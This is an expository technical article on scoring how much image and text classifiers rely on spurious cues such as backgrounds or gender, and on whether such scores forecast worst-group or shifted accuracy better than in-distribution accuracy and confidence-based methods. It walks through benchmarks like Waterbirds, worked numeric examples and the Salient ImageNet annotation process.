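# Measuring a classifier's reliance on spurious features to forecast its accuracy under distribution shift

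## What a reliance score measures and what it is asked to forecast

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and can pick up any regularity that helps on those examples, including ones nobody intended. Photographs usually show cows on pasture and camels in deserts, so a network may learn to treat green ground as evidence for "cow" and then mislabel a cow on sand. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, retell the case of a network that was meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but had learned to detect the metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the picture.

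Ordinary testing tends to miss this because the test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures, so the cows still stand on grass. A reliance score is any number meant to measure how far a classifier's decisions depend on such accompanying cues rather than on the object itself. Researchers hope to use it to identify models that will do badly on other data before anyone has collected and labelled that data.

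### The classifier's parts, and two kinds of feature

A network passes the image through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, its activations. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call each activation in the last layer but one (the penultimate layer) a neural feature. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, has 2,048 of them. The final linear layer, or head, holds one weight for every pair of class and neural feature, and computes a score (logit) for each class:

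$$z_i(x) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, r_j(x) + b_i$$

Here $r_j(x)$ is the activation of neural feature $j$ on image $x$, $w_{ij}$ is its weight for class $i$, and $b_i$ is a constant. The model predicts the class with the highest logit. Because the logit is a sum, we can calculate how much each feature contributes to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature responding to water has activation 3 and weight 0.5 for "otter", while a feature responding to the animal's face has activation 2 and weight 0.6. Water then adds 1.5 to the otter logit and the face adds 1.2. If the otter is on a lawn instead, the otter logit loses the 1.5 from water, and the prediction changes if another class now has a higher logit.

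Water is the spurious feature in this example. Singla and Feizi define a core attribute of a class as one that is always part of the object's definition, and a spurious attribute as one that is likely to occur with the object but is not part of it. The otter example comes from *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022), which stresses that a feature is spurious only in relation to a particular class. Water is spurious for "otter" but not for "lakeshore". One neural feature in the paper's network responds to flowers, which makes it core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". Of the spurious features the paper reports in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 63.8% were core for some other class. Deleting the water feature from a network would therefore make it worse at recognizing some classes and better at recognizing others.

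*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) defines "spurious" differently. A bird feeder that often appears with hummingbirds is only a correlated feature until the classifier uses it as a feature of the class, which makes it spurious. It is harmful if the feeder alone, with no bird in the image, is enough for the classifier to predict "hummingbird". Under this definition, a feature is spurious only if the model relies on it. Singla and Feizi's definition doesn't depend on the model, so one can still ask how much a given model relies on a spurious feature.

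A more awkward problem with the definition is that "not part of the object" is a judgment of relevance, while a forecast of accuracy on new data concerns generalization, and an irrelevant cue can still generalize. Bell and Wang surveyed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that used a formal causal definition of spuriousness. Researchers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed to generalize, was one a human would not use, or did social harm. Bell and Wang give the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, where neither causes the other but one predicts the other well because both follow the phase of the moon. Similarly, if otters appeared in water everywhere a model was used, relying on water would barely reduce its accuracy. A reliance score can forecast failure only where the correlation between the cue and the label does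 not hold in the new data.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds

Distribution shift means that new data come from a different source than the training data, or carry different correlations between cue and label. Shifted accuracy is accuracy on such data, and in-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the training source. To study cues that stop predicting the label in a controlled way, researchers can divide the data into groups, one for each combination of class and spurious attribute, and report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group.

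The standard benchmark for it is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, all others as landbirds. Water backgrounds show ocean or lakes, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of each bird type sits on the matching background:

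| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the four counts but assigns them to the groups in a different order. The table follows Sagawa and colleagues, who created the dataset and assign the count of 56 to waterbirds on land. The 4,555 images with matching backgrounds are aligned examples, in which the background indicates the correct class. The other 240 are conflicting examples. In the test set, each bird type is split evenly between land and water backgrounds.

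Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to minimize average error, the usual objective, and it reached 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% worst-group accuracy. They weighted each group in the average by its share of the training data, so the average estimates in-distribution accuracy. Waterbirds on land get about 1.2% of the weight, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy.

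The same construction works for other cues. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the task was to classify hair color and the spurious attribute was gender. Standard training gave an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. For text, Sagawa and colleagues used MultiNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" appear unusually often in the dataset's contradictions because of how crowd workers wrote the sentences. Average accuracy was 82.5%, and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

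### Present, decodable, used

A claim that a model "has" a spurious feature needs different evidence depending on whether it means that the cue is present in the image, that someone could decode it from the network's activations, or that the model uses it to make its decision.

The presence of a spurious feature is a property of the image. In Waterbirds, it is known from how the dataset was built. For ordinary photographs, people have to annotate it or use another network's features instead.

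Researchers usually test whether a cue is decodable by training a probe, a small and often linear classifier, to predict the cue from the frozen network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but this doesn't show whether later computation uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) demonstrates this with a network small enough to check by hand. The input is three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. Three hidden units compute $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and the output weights are 0, 1 and 0. A probe on the first unit recovers $i+j$ perfectly, but deleting that unit would not change any output.

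The same is true of full-sized networks. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained probes on untrained networks. The probes decoded color perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, and on a second dataset they decoded shape and texture with over 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 4.3%. An untrained network has not learned to use any feature, so a high probe score on a trained network is weak evidence that it uses the feature unless the score is at least compared with that of an untrained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe may also succeed by picking up something correlated with the property it is meant to detect.

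The distinction between what a model's features encode and what its head uses matters most for models that have been trained to be robust. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, examined a CelebA hair-color model trained with group DRO, a method that minimizes the error on the worst group. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.3%, but a probe could still recover gender from its features with 92.5% accuracy. When they replaced the head with one trained on the biased data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, about what standard training gives. They point out that neither result shows that the original head used gender. A score based on the probe would have rated the model as heavily reliant on gender, even though its decisions were fairly robust.

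Core features can also be decodable but underused. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a standard model on their own rebuild of Waterbirds and got 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test images. The same model scored 93.7% on birds against a plain grey background. Even a model trained without any conflicting examples went from 38.4% to 94%. The network had learned the birds well enough, but the head gave too much weight to the background.

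A model may use a feature even if a probe fails to recover it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, to count objects. They copied activations from the network's run on one image into its run on another and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the middle layers, copying a single object's activations could change the count, although probes recovered the count from such patches only poorly. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but the copying had no effect. This result from one network on one synthetic task shows that what a probe recovers and what the model uses can differ in both directions, but not how often they do.

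To establish use, one has to change something and see whether the output moves. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, give a clean definition. Let $c$ be the class the model predicts for image $x$, and let $x^{\setminus q}$ be the same image with cue $q$ removed. The effect of the cue is

$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})$$

and a positive value means that the model relies on $q$ for that prediction. The label need not change. On Waterbirds the removal is easy, because the bird can stay fixed while the background goes. On real photographs and in text it is harder, and researchers often settle for a comparison between examples they already have. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, collects examples where the cue is present but the true label contradicts it, and checks whether the model predicts the cue's label there more often than it does when the cue is absent.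 That is weaker evidence, since the two sets of texts may differ in other ways, and *UNMASK* treats it as a screen to run before generating altered texts.

### How far inside the model each score looks

Published reliance scores differ in how much they depend on the internals of the model being judged, and two of the main families barely use them. These families take their neural features from a surrogate model, a separate network that researchers have usually trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input, because the features of such networks tend to match attributes people can name. Human annotators look at a few pictures per feature and mark it as core or spurious for the class.

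Ranking scores use the surrogate to choose images. Wang and colleagues rank the images within each class by how strongly the surrogate's spurious features respond to them, then run the judged model on the images at both ends of the ranking and record the drop in accuracy. This method needs only predictions from the judged model.

Noise scores use the surrogate to find core and spurious regions in an image. Singla and Feizi turn each feature's activations into a soft mask over the image, add random noise inside one type of region, and measure how much accuracy the model being evaluated loses. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) refines this into a single number that accounts for the model's general tolerance of noise. Because these scores come from changing the image, they are closer to testing whether the model uses a cue. However, Wang and colleagues object that the corrupted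 images fall outside the data the model was built for. The method also requires the cue to have a location in the image, and Singla and Feizi concede that it may miss signals such as gender or race.

Only internal scores use the judged model's own weights and activations. Deng and colleagues, for instance, average the model's features separately for images with and without an attribute. They then project the direction between the two averages out of every feature vector and measure how accuracy changes with the head left unchanged. They caution that this direction can also carry class information. Internal scores also make it easiest to confuse information that can be decoded from the activations with information the model uses, since many quantities computed from activations don't involve the head.

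The term "neural features" covers all of these, which can mislead. If a ranking score forecasts well, that is evidence that it is a good way to pick test images, but it isn't evidence that looking inside the model being evaluated helps.

### The forecasting question

For a model $m$, let $A(m)$ be its in-distribution accuracy, $S(m)$ its shifted or worst-group accuracy, and $R(m)$ a reliance score computed before anyone has labelled the shifted data. Across many collections of models, $A$ and $S$ rise together, so a score that correlates with $S$ may add no information beyond $A$. The fair test fits a baseline forecast of $S$ from $A$ alone and another from $A$ and $R$ together, then compares their errors on models used in neither fit. $R$ should predict effective robustness, which is the difference between $S(m)$ and the value expected from $A(m)$. The baseline should also include the model's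 confidence on in-distribution data, because collecting it takes no extra work.

Under default settings, Sagawa and colleagues' standard model and their group DRO model had average accuracies of 97.3% and 97.4% on Waterbirds, but worst-group accuracies of 60.0% and 76.9%. A good reliance score should separate these two models, which in-distribution accuracy can hardly do.

The condition about labels is stricter than it looks. Anyone with a balanced test set and group labels can measure worst-group accuracy directly and doesn't need a forecast. Ranking scores come close to measuring it directly too. On Waterbirds, Wang and colleagues found that their background features put the waterbirds on land at the bottom of the waterbird ranking, so accuracy on the lowest-ranked images is nearly a direct estimate of accuracy on a group whose background conflicts with its label. This is useful because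 nobody had to label each image's background, but it should count as sampling the target rather than as an indicator derived from the model.

The shift also has to be of the right kind. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) makes almost the same comparison, between in-distribution accuracy and other measures computed from a network and its in-distribution data. It reports that geometric properties of the features are better predictors than accuracy. However, its new data consist of classes the network has never seen, which require a new classification head on top of the old features. The result therefore doesn't involve the original head, where Kirichenko and colleagues found the problem on Waterbirds.

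## When in-distribution accuracy forecasts shifted accuracy and when it fails

In-distribution accuracy is the baseline that a reliance score has to beat, and on many shifts it is a very good forecast. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. In plots of shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy, the models fell close to a single line on most of the shifts.

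Miller and colleagues tested 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, on CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect the same kind of photographs. The line relating in-distribution accuracy to shifted accuracy had an $R^2$ of 0.995, meaning it accounted for 99.5% of the variance between models. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a similar re-collection, $R^2$ was 0.996. For 162 models tested on satellite images from later years than the training images, it was 0.984. In the satellite test, they measured accuracy on the worst-performing region of the world, so worst-group accuracy can follow the trend too. Changing the size of the training set, the length of training or the hyperparameters moved models along the line but not off it.

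### The probit scale and effective robustness

The lines are straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a line plotted in raw percentages would have to bend near the top. Miller and colleagues therefore apply the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$ to both accuracies, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 97.7% becomes 2.

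They justify the scale with a simple model. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the input be $x = \mu y$ plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, so its accuracy is

$$A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

and $\Phi^{-1}(A)$ is the classifier's signal-to-noise ratio. Now shift the data by changing the mean to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the noise to $\gamma\sigma$. The transformed accuracy on the new data is

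$$\Phi^{-1}(S) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

In many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, leaving a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With a slope of 0.7, models at 90%, 95% and 99% in-distribution accuracy would have 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8% shifted accuracy. Each additional point of in-distribution accuracy raises shifted accuracy more when in-distribution accuracy is already high, so the raw percentages don't form a straight line.

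*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) explains the trend differently. It assumes that two models agree in their predictions more often than their accuracies alone would imply, and shows that a linear trend must then follow unless the shift is too large.

Effective robustness is the vertical distance from the line. If the fitted line has slope $a$ and intercept $b$, the effective robustness of model $m$ is

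$$S(m) - \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(A(m)) + b\big)$$

A model with 95% in-distribution accuracy and 90% shifted accuracy would be 2.5 points above the line in the example. Miller and colleagues found models above the line when they applied ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 classes without training them on CIFAR-10. Pretrained networks returned to the line after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

The derivation assumes that the shift direction $\Delta$ is independent of the classifier, so the trend should fail when it isn't. Reversing a spurious cue violates this assumption. The classifier relies on the cue because the cue predicted the label in training, so the reversal moves the data along a direction that $\theta$ already gives weight to. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can become highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the models picks the direction, and a reversed cue can have a similar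 effect without an adversary.

Two other limits matter when comparing in-distribution accuracy with reliance scores. First, fitting the line takes labelled shifted data for at least some models. Without such data, in-distribution accuracy ranks models but doesn't give their shifted accuracy. Second, an $R^2$ of 0.99 across models that range from poor to excellent is little help in comparing two models with nearly the same accuracy, which is the comparison people usually face when choosing a model.

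Miller and colleagues also found shifts where in-distribution accuracy did not precisely track shifted accuracy. On Camelyon17, where a model must detect tumor tissue in slides from a hospital it has not seen, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital's slides. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. On CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, $R^2$ was 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. Neither result shows that the models relied on a spurious cue. Hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue, and some models may simply handle those differences better than others.

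### Two heads with the same accuracy

A small example shows how a spurious cue can separate two models that in-distribution accuracy can't tell apart. Suppose a network has one core and one spurious feature. For a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, their activations are

$$r_c = 2y + \varepsilon_c, \qquad r_s = 2ky + \varepsilon_s$$

where the noise terms are independent and standard normal. The cue is aligned ($k = 1$) in 95% of examples and conflicting ($k = -1$) in the other 5%. The head predicts the sign of $w_c r_c + w_s r_s$. It is right when that sum has the same sign as $y$. Multiplied by $y$, the sum has mean $2(w_c + k w_s)$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{w_c^2 + w_s^2}$, so

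$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2(w_c + k w_s)}{\sqrt{w_c^2 + w_s^2}}\right)$$

With weights $(1, 0)$ the fraction is 2 for either value of $k$, and accuracy is $\Phi(2) = 97.7\%$ in every group. With weights $(1, 0.85)$ the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1.7225} \approx 1.312$. Accuracy is $\Phi(3.7/1.312) = \Phi(2.82) = 99.8\%$ on aligned examples and $\Phi(0.3/1.312) = \Phi(0.23) = 59.0\%$ on conflicting ones. Overall accuracy is $0.95 \times 99.8\% + 0.05 \times 59.0\%$, which is again 97.7%. The same formula gives the other rows:

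| Weights (core, spurious) | Aligned | Conflicting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| (1, 0.3) | 99.4% | 91.0% | 98.9% |
| (1, 0.85) | 99.8% | 59.0% | 97.7% |
| (1, 2) | 99.6% | 18.6% | 95.6% |

On 1,000 held-out examples, 50 of them conflicting, the heads with weights $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.85)$ would each make about 23 errors. About one of the first head's errors would be on the conflicting examples, compared with about 20 of the second's.

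The ratio of spurious to core weight is 0 for one of these heads and 0.85 for the other. Counting errors on the 50 conflicting examples would also distinguish them, and would give the accuracy directly, so an internal score helps most when conflicting examples are missing or unlabelled. If every training and test example were aligned, the best head would weight the core and spurious features equally, and would get 99.8% accuracy on the test set but 50% on conflicting examples. The weights would reveal this problem, which errors on that test set could not.

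Reading the weights is easy here only because we know which feature is spurious and that the two features have the same scale. In a real network, researchers have to establish which features are spurious and how their scales compare.

### Inverse trends

In the same table, as the spurious weight rises from 0 to 0.3, overall accuracy improves from 97.7% to 98.9% while accuracy on conflicting examples drops from 97.7% to 91.0%. Above 0.3, both fall. Whether a study finds a positive or a negative correlation would therefore depend on which heads it included.

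Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) reported this kind of pattern on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They froze all but the head of ten networks that differed in pretraining seed, then retrained each head with ten random seeds for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), producing 1,000 models. Among heads on the same frozen network, shifted accuracy mostly fell as in-distribution accuracy rose, and the number of epochs accounted for most of the difference. Because these heads used identical features, the trade-off had to come from how they weighted them.

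The range of in-distribution accuracy was narrow, so Teney and colleagues also trained heads in batches of 24, with a penalty that pushed the heads in each batch to rely on different features. These heads covered a wider range and made it obvious that shifted accuracy could fall as in-distribution accuracy rose. They also showed a rising trend, as if shifted accuracy peaked and then declined while the head kept fitting the training hospitals.

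They argue that earlier studies missed inverse trends because of how they sampled models. When they kept only the heads trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks into one plot, the inverse trend disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar in-distribution accuracy and widely varying shifted accuracy. Studies that first select each model for its in-distribution accuracy also discard the models that would show the trade-off.

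Four of five further datasets showed inverse correlations, to differing extents. One was Waterbirds, where in-distribution accuracy and shifted accuracy peaked at different epochs. On Camelyon17, the pattern was hard to see for some of the ten networks. Teney and colleagues don't claim to know how common inverse correlations are. Their result shows that one can't assume a positive trend, but it doesn't show that in-distribution accuracy is usually a bad guide.

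*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant "nuisance" features, can be enough to produce an inverse trend, as spurious cues can. A model below the trend may therefore have memorized noise, which a score that measures reliance only on named cues would not be expected to detect.

Classifiers with similar in-distribution accuracy can generalize differently. In a well-known case, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI with different random seeds. As Teney and colleagues recount, the copies had similar accuracy on MultiNLI but varied widely on HANS, which tests whether a model wrongly concludes that one sentence follows from another because the two share words. A forecast from MultiNLI accuracy would have been nearly the same for every copy. Chou and colleagues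 observed something similar in image networks trained with different hyperparameters, although their new data had new classes. Such collections of models are a good test for a reliance score because in-distribution accuracy leaves much of the variation in generalization unexplained.

### Benchmarks on which the trend hides spurious reliance

Many benchmarks show a clean positive trend between in-distribution and shifted accuracy, which is surprising if relying on spurious cues is common and harmful. One possible explanation is that the cues rarely matter in natural data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks instead don't change the spurious correlations enough to hurt the models that use them. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on spurious features,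 and show that when those conditions hold, the two accuracies should not have the strong positive correlation found in most leading benchmarks.

On a benchmark where in-distribution accuracy predicts shifted accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.99, a reliance score can add almost nothing to the forecast, so a score that fails there may still be a valid measure of reliance. But a benchmark chosen because this trend is weak favors the score, and success on it doesn't show that the score is useful on the shifts people usually encounter.

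*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a method that searches within a benchmark for shifted examples on which shifted accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with in-distribution accuracy. The method uses a table recording which of several hundred to several thousand models classified each shifted example correctly, and it selects a subset of a chosen size. Checking every subset is infeasible, so OODSelect gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent.

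Some of the resulting subsets are large. On chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation across models was 0.86 on the full set of 71,433 images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. On camera-trap photographs of wildlife at a new location, it was 0.89 on all 6,122 images and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. The selected photographs tended to show animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded ones looked more like the training data, such as a bobcat centered in the frame in daylight. On PACS, however, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons must recognize sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation (−0.3 or lower) had only 250 of 3,929 images.

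In the X-ray result, accuracy on the full set can rise with in-distribution accuracy even though it falls on a subset containing 77% of the data, because the average depends on how much accuracy changes as well as on how many images there are. This requires accuracy on the remaining 23% to rise more than three times as steeply as accuracy on the subset falls.

A search for a negative correlation could find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset with one group of models and measured the correlation on others. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and subsets made of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the method isn't simply selecting hard or mislabelled images. These checks make it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of the models used for selection, but they don't show that a spurious cue causes it. In the X-ray subset, 68%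 of cases were in the category "pleural other", compared with 61% in the full set, but this difference between the patients doesn't identify what the models were using.

Average accuracy over all shifted data can closely follow the trend with in-distribution accuracy even when models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse on an identifiable part of the shifted data. A reliance score that forecasts the average poorly might still forecast accuracy on that part, but this will be visible only if the researchers evaluating the score report that accuracy separately.

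### Forecasts from unlabelled target data

Several methods forecast accuracy using unlabelled images from the new setting, which are often available before labels are. These methods are stronger baselines than in-distribution accuracy because they use the target data, and they still don't need access to the model's internals.

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, sets a threshold on the model's confidence so that the share of held-out in-distribution examples above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. The forecast is the share of unlabelled target examples above the same threshold. A simpler method, difference of confidences, uses the drop in average confidence between the two datasets.

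In the two-feature example, confidence grows with the distance of the weighted sum from zero, so we can calculate what ATC would forecast if the cue became conflicting in every example. For the head with weights $(1, 0)$, it forecasts 97.7%, which is correct. For $(1, 0.85)$, it forecasts about 69%, when the true accuracy is 59.0%. That is too high, but anyone who had expected 97.7% would still know to expect a drop. For $(1, 2)$, it forecasts about 61%, when the true accuracy is 18.6%. Confidence doesn't depend on which side of zero the sum falls, so when a reversed cue pushes the sum far to the wrong side, the head is as confident as it would be if the sum were equally far to the correct side.

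The second family compares models with each other. Forecasting a model's shifted accuracy from the accuracy trend requires labelled shifted data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead measured how often pairs of models make the same prediction, which needs no labels. Where accuracies follow a line on the probit scale, agreement follows a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. One can therefore fit the line to agreement rates and use it to forecast each model's shifted accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy. Where the accuracy trend is weak, the agreement trend is weak as well, so a poor fit suggests that the forecast is unreliable. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* shows that the match between the two trends arises even in linear classifiers.

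However, an agreement forecast places every model on the line, so it has no way to forecast effective robustness.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison of these methods, *ODP-Bench*, testing ten of them on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by forecast and by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 is a perfect match. On the three datasets built around spurious correlations, they forecast accuracy on a group chosen in advance as the worst: waterbirds on land, blond men in CelebA, and ill women in CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset.

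| Target data | ATC | Difference of confidences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| CheXpert, worst group | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 |

Methods that rank ImageNet models almost perfectly on a re-collected test set mostly fail on these groups. Difference of confidences did well on Waterbirds but ranked models in roughly reverse order on CheXpert. The Waterbirds result is weak evidence because each dataset had only 30 models, built from two architectures with three kinds of pretraining each.

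Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the cause. Standard models tend to confidently classify blond men as not blond because they have learned to associate blond hair with women. The head with weights $(1, 2)$ fails in the same way.

Part of the difficulty, though, comes from the test itself, because every image in such a target group has the same label. One of the ten methods, confidence optimal transport, compares the mix of labels a model predicts on the target with the mix of true labels in the validation data. It would estimate low accuracy for a model that correctly labeled every target image a waterbird, because most of the validation images are landbirds. That probably explains its rank correlation of −0.96 on Waterbirds, which is nearly a perfect ranking in reverse.

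Another experiment suggests that single-label targets don't fully explain the failures. Yu and colleagues applied five of the methods, including ATC, difference of confidences and agreement but not confidence optimal transport, to each class of PACS separately. These targets also have only one label each but no strong spurious correlation, and the average rank correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 in every class. For these five methods, the spurious correlation seems to make the forecasts fail, so a reliance score has the most room to improve on behavior-based forecasts when that correlation is strong.

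## Finding and labelling the features that carry spurious cues

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has about two million pairs of a class and a neural feature, none labelled as spurious. Singla and Feizi kept five features per class and paid people to label them.

### A surrogate with recognizable features

In an ordinary network, pixel changes too small to see can sharply raise a feature's activation, so an image optimized to activate the feature often looks like noise. Singla and Feizi therefore took their features from a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training. At each step, this kind of training searches for the small change $\delta$ to the image that most increases the loss $\ell$, and then trains the network $f_\theta$ on the changed image:

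$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le 3}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The limit of 3 applies to the length of $\delta$ as a vector of pixel changes. If a change of that length were spread evenly over a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, each value would change by about 0.008, or two of 256 brightness levels.

A network that withstands such changes can't rely much on patterns that faint noise could create or erase. Only a visible change to the image can raise one of its features by much, and that change usually looks like something people can name, such as water or feathers. But robust networks are less accurate. *Spurious Features Everywhere* lists ImageNet accuracies of 57.9% for Singla and Feizi's robust network and 81.2% for a standard ResNet-50. Nobody needs to deploy the surrogate, but its lower accuracy may mean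 that it has learned fewer cues.

### Choosing five features per class

Singla and Feizi rank the features for class $i$ by their average contribution to the class's logit. They take the training images that the robust network assigns to class $i$, compute the mean activation $\bar r_j(i)$ of each feature over those images, and multiply it by the head weight:

$$\text{importance}_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\bar r_j(i)$$

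Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the network assigns five images to "otter", and one of them shows a feeding bowl at a zoo:

| Feature | Activation on each image | Mean | Weight | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal's face | 2, 2, 3, 2, 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.44 |
| Water | 3, 4, 3, 0, 2 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.20 |
| Feeding bowl | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

For water, the five activations add up to 12, so the mean is 2.4, and $2.4 \times 0.5 = 1.20$. The bowl ranks last even though it adds 3.5 to the logit of the fifth image, more than the face and the water together. A cue that is rare but decisive can therefore drop out of the top five.

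An earlier method chose features that were statistically related to the model's errors. Singla and Feizi rejected it because a model can use a spurious feature to classify every image of a class correctly, which leaves no errors to relate the feature to. The importance formula avoids this problem because it doesn't use the model's errors.

### What the annotators saw

For each pair of class and feature, Singla and Feizi showed workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the five images that activated the feature most among those assigned to the class. A heatmap on each image marked where the feature was active. The workers also saw a "feature attack", a copy of each image altered to increase the feature's activation, which exaggerates whatever the feature responds to. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the feature attack showed that the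 feature responded to the wires.

The heatmaps come from neural activation maps. Just before the final averaging step, the network has a grid of activations for each feature, which shows how strongly the feature responds in each part of the image. Rescaling this grid from 0 to 1 and enlarging it to the image's size gives a soft mask. In a ResNet-50, the grid is only 7 by 7 for an image of the usual size, so the mask has blurry edges.

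Five workers judged each pair. They decided whether the feature focused on the main object, a separate object or the background, and explained their choice. The feature counted as core if at least three chose the main object, and as spurious if at least three chose one of the other answers.

The wording of the question affected how workers labelled features. When Singla and Feizi first described a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the label, workers marked limbs as spurious for "dog", since a dog without visible limbs is still recognizable. The final version asked whether the attribute was part of the object. Some votes were still close. Wang and colleagues show a feature of the class "Alpine ibex" that three workers placed on the mountain or the background and two on the animal, and it counts as spurious just as it would have after a unanimous vote.

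The first study covered 232 classes, mostly ones on which a standard or a robust ResNet-50 had done especially well or badly. Workers marked 160 of the 1,160 features as spurious, or 13.8%. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi then had the other 768 classes annotated for *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, and workers marked 468 of 3,840 features as spurious, or 12.2%. The rates are similar, so the unusual choice of classes in the first study seems to have had little effect on its rate. Across both studies, workers labelled 5,000 class-feature pairs and marked 630 as spurious, in 357 classes.

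### Extending the labels to more images

A label based on five images is useful for testing models only if the feature responds to the same thing in many other images. In the first study, Singla and Feizi took the 65 images of each class that most activated a feature, about 5% of the class's training images. From these, they showed workers the five with the highest activation and the five with the lowest, and asked whether the heatmaps highlighted the same attribute in both sets. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%), most workers said yes.

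The larger study set a harder test. It used the top 260 images per pair, about 20% of the class, and showed workers 15 heatmaps in three panels. The validation rates were:

| Type of feature | Pairs | Validated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 4,370 | 4,216 | 96.48% |
| Spurious | 630 | 547 | 86.83% |
| All | 5,000 | 4,763 | 95.26% |

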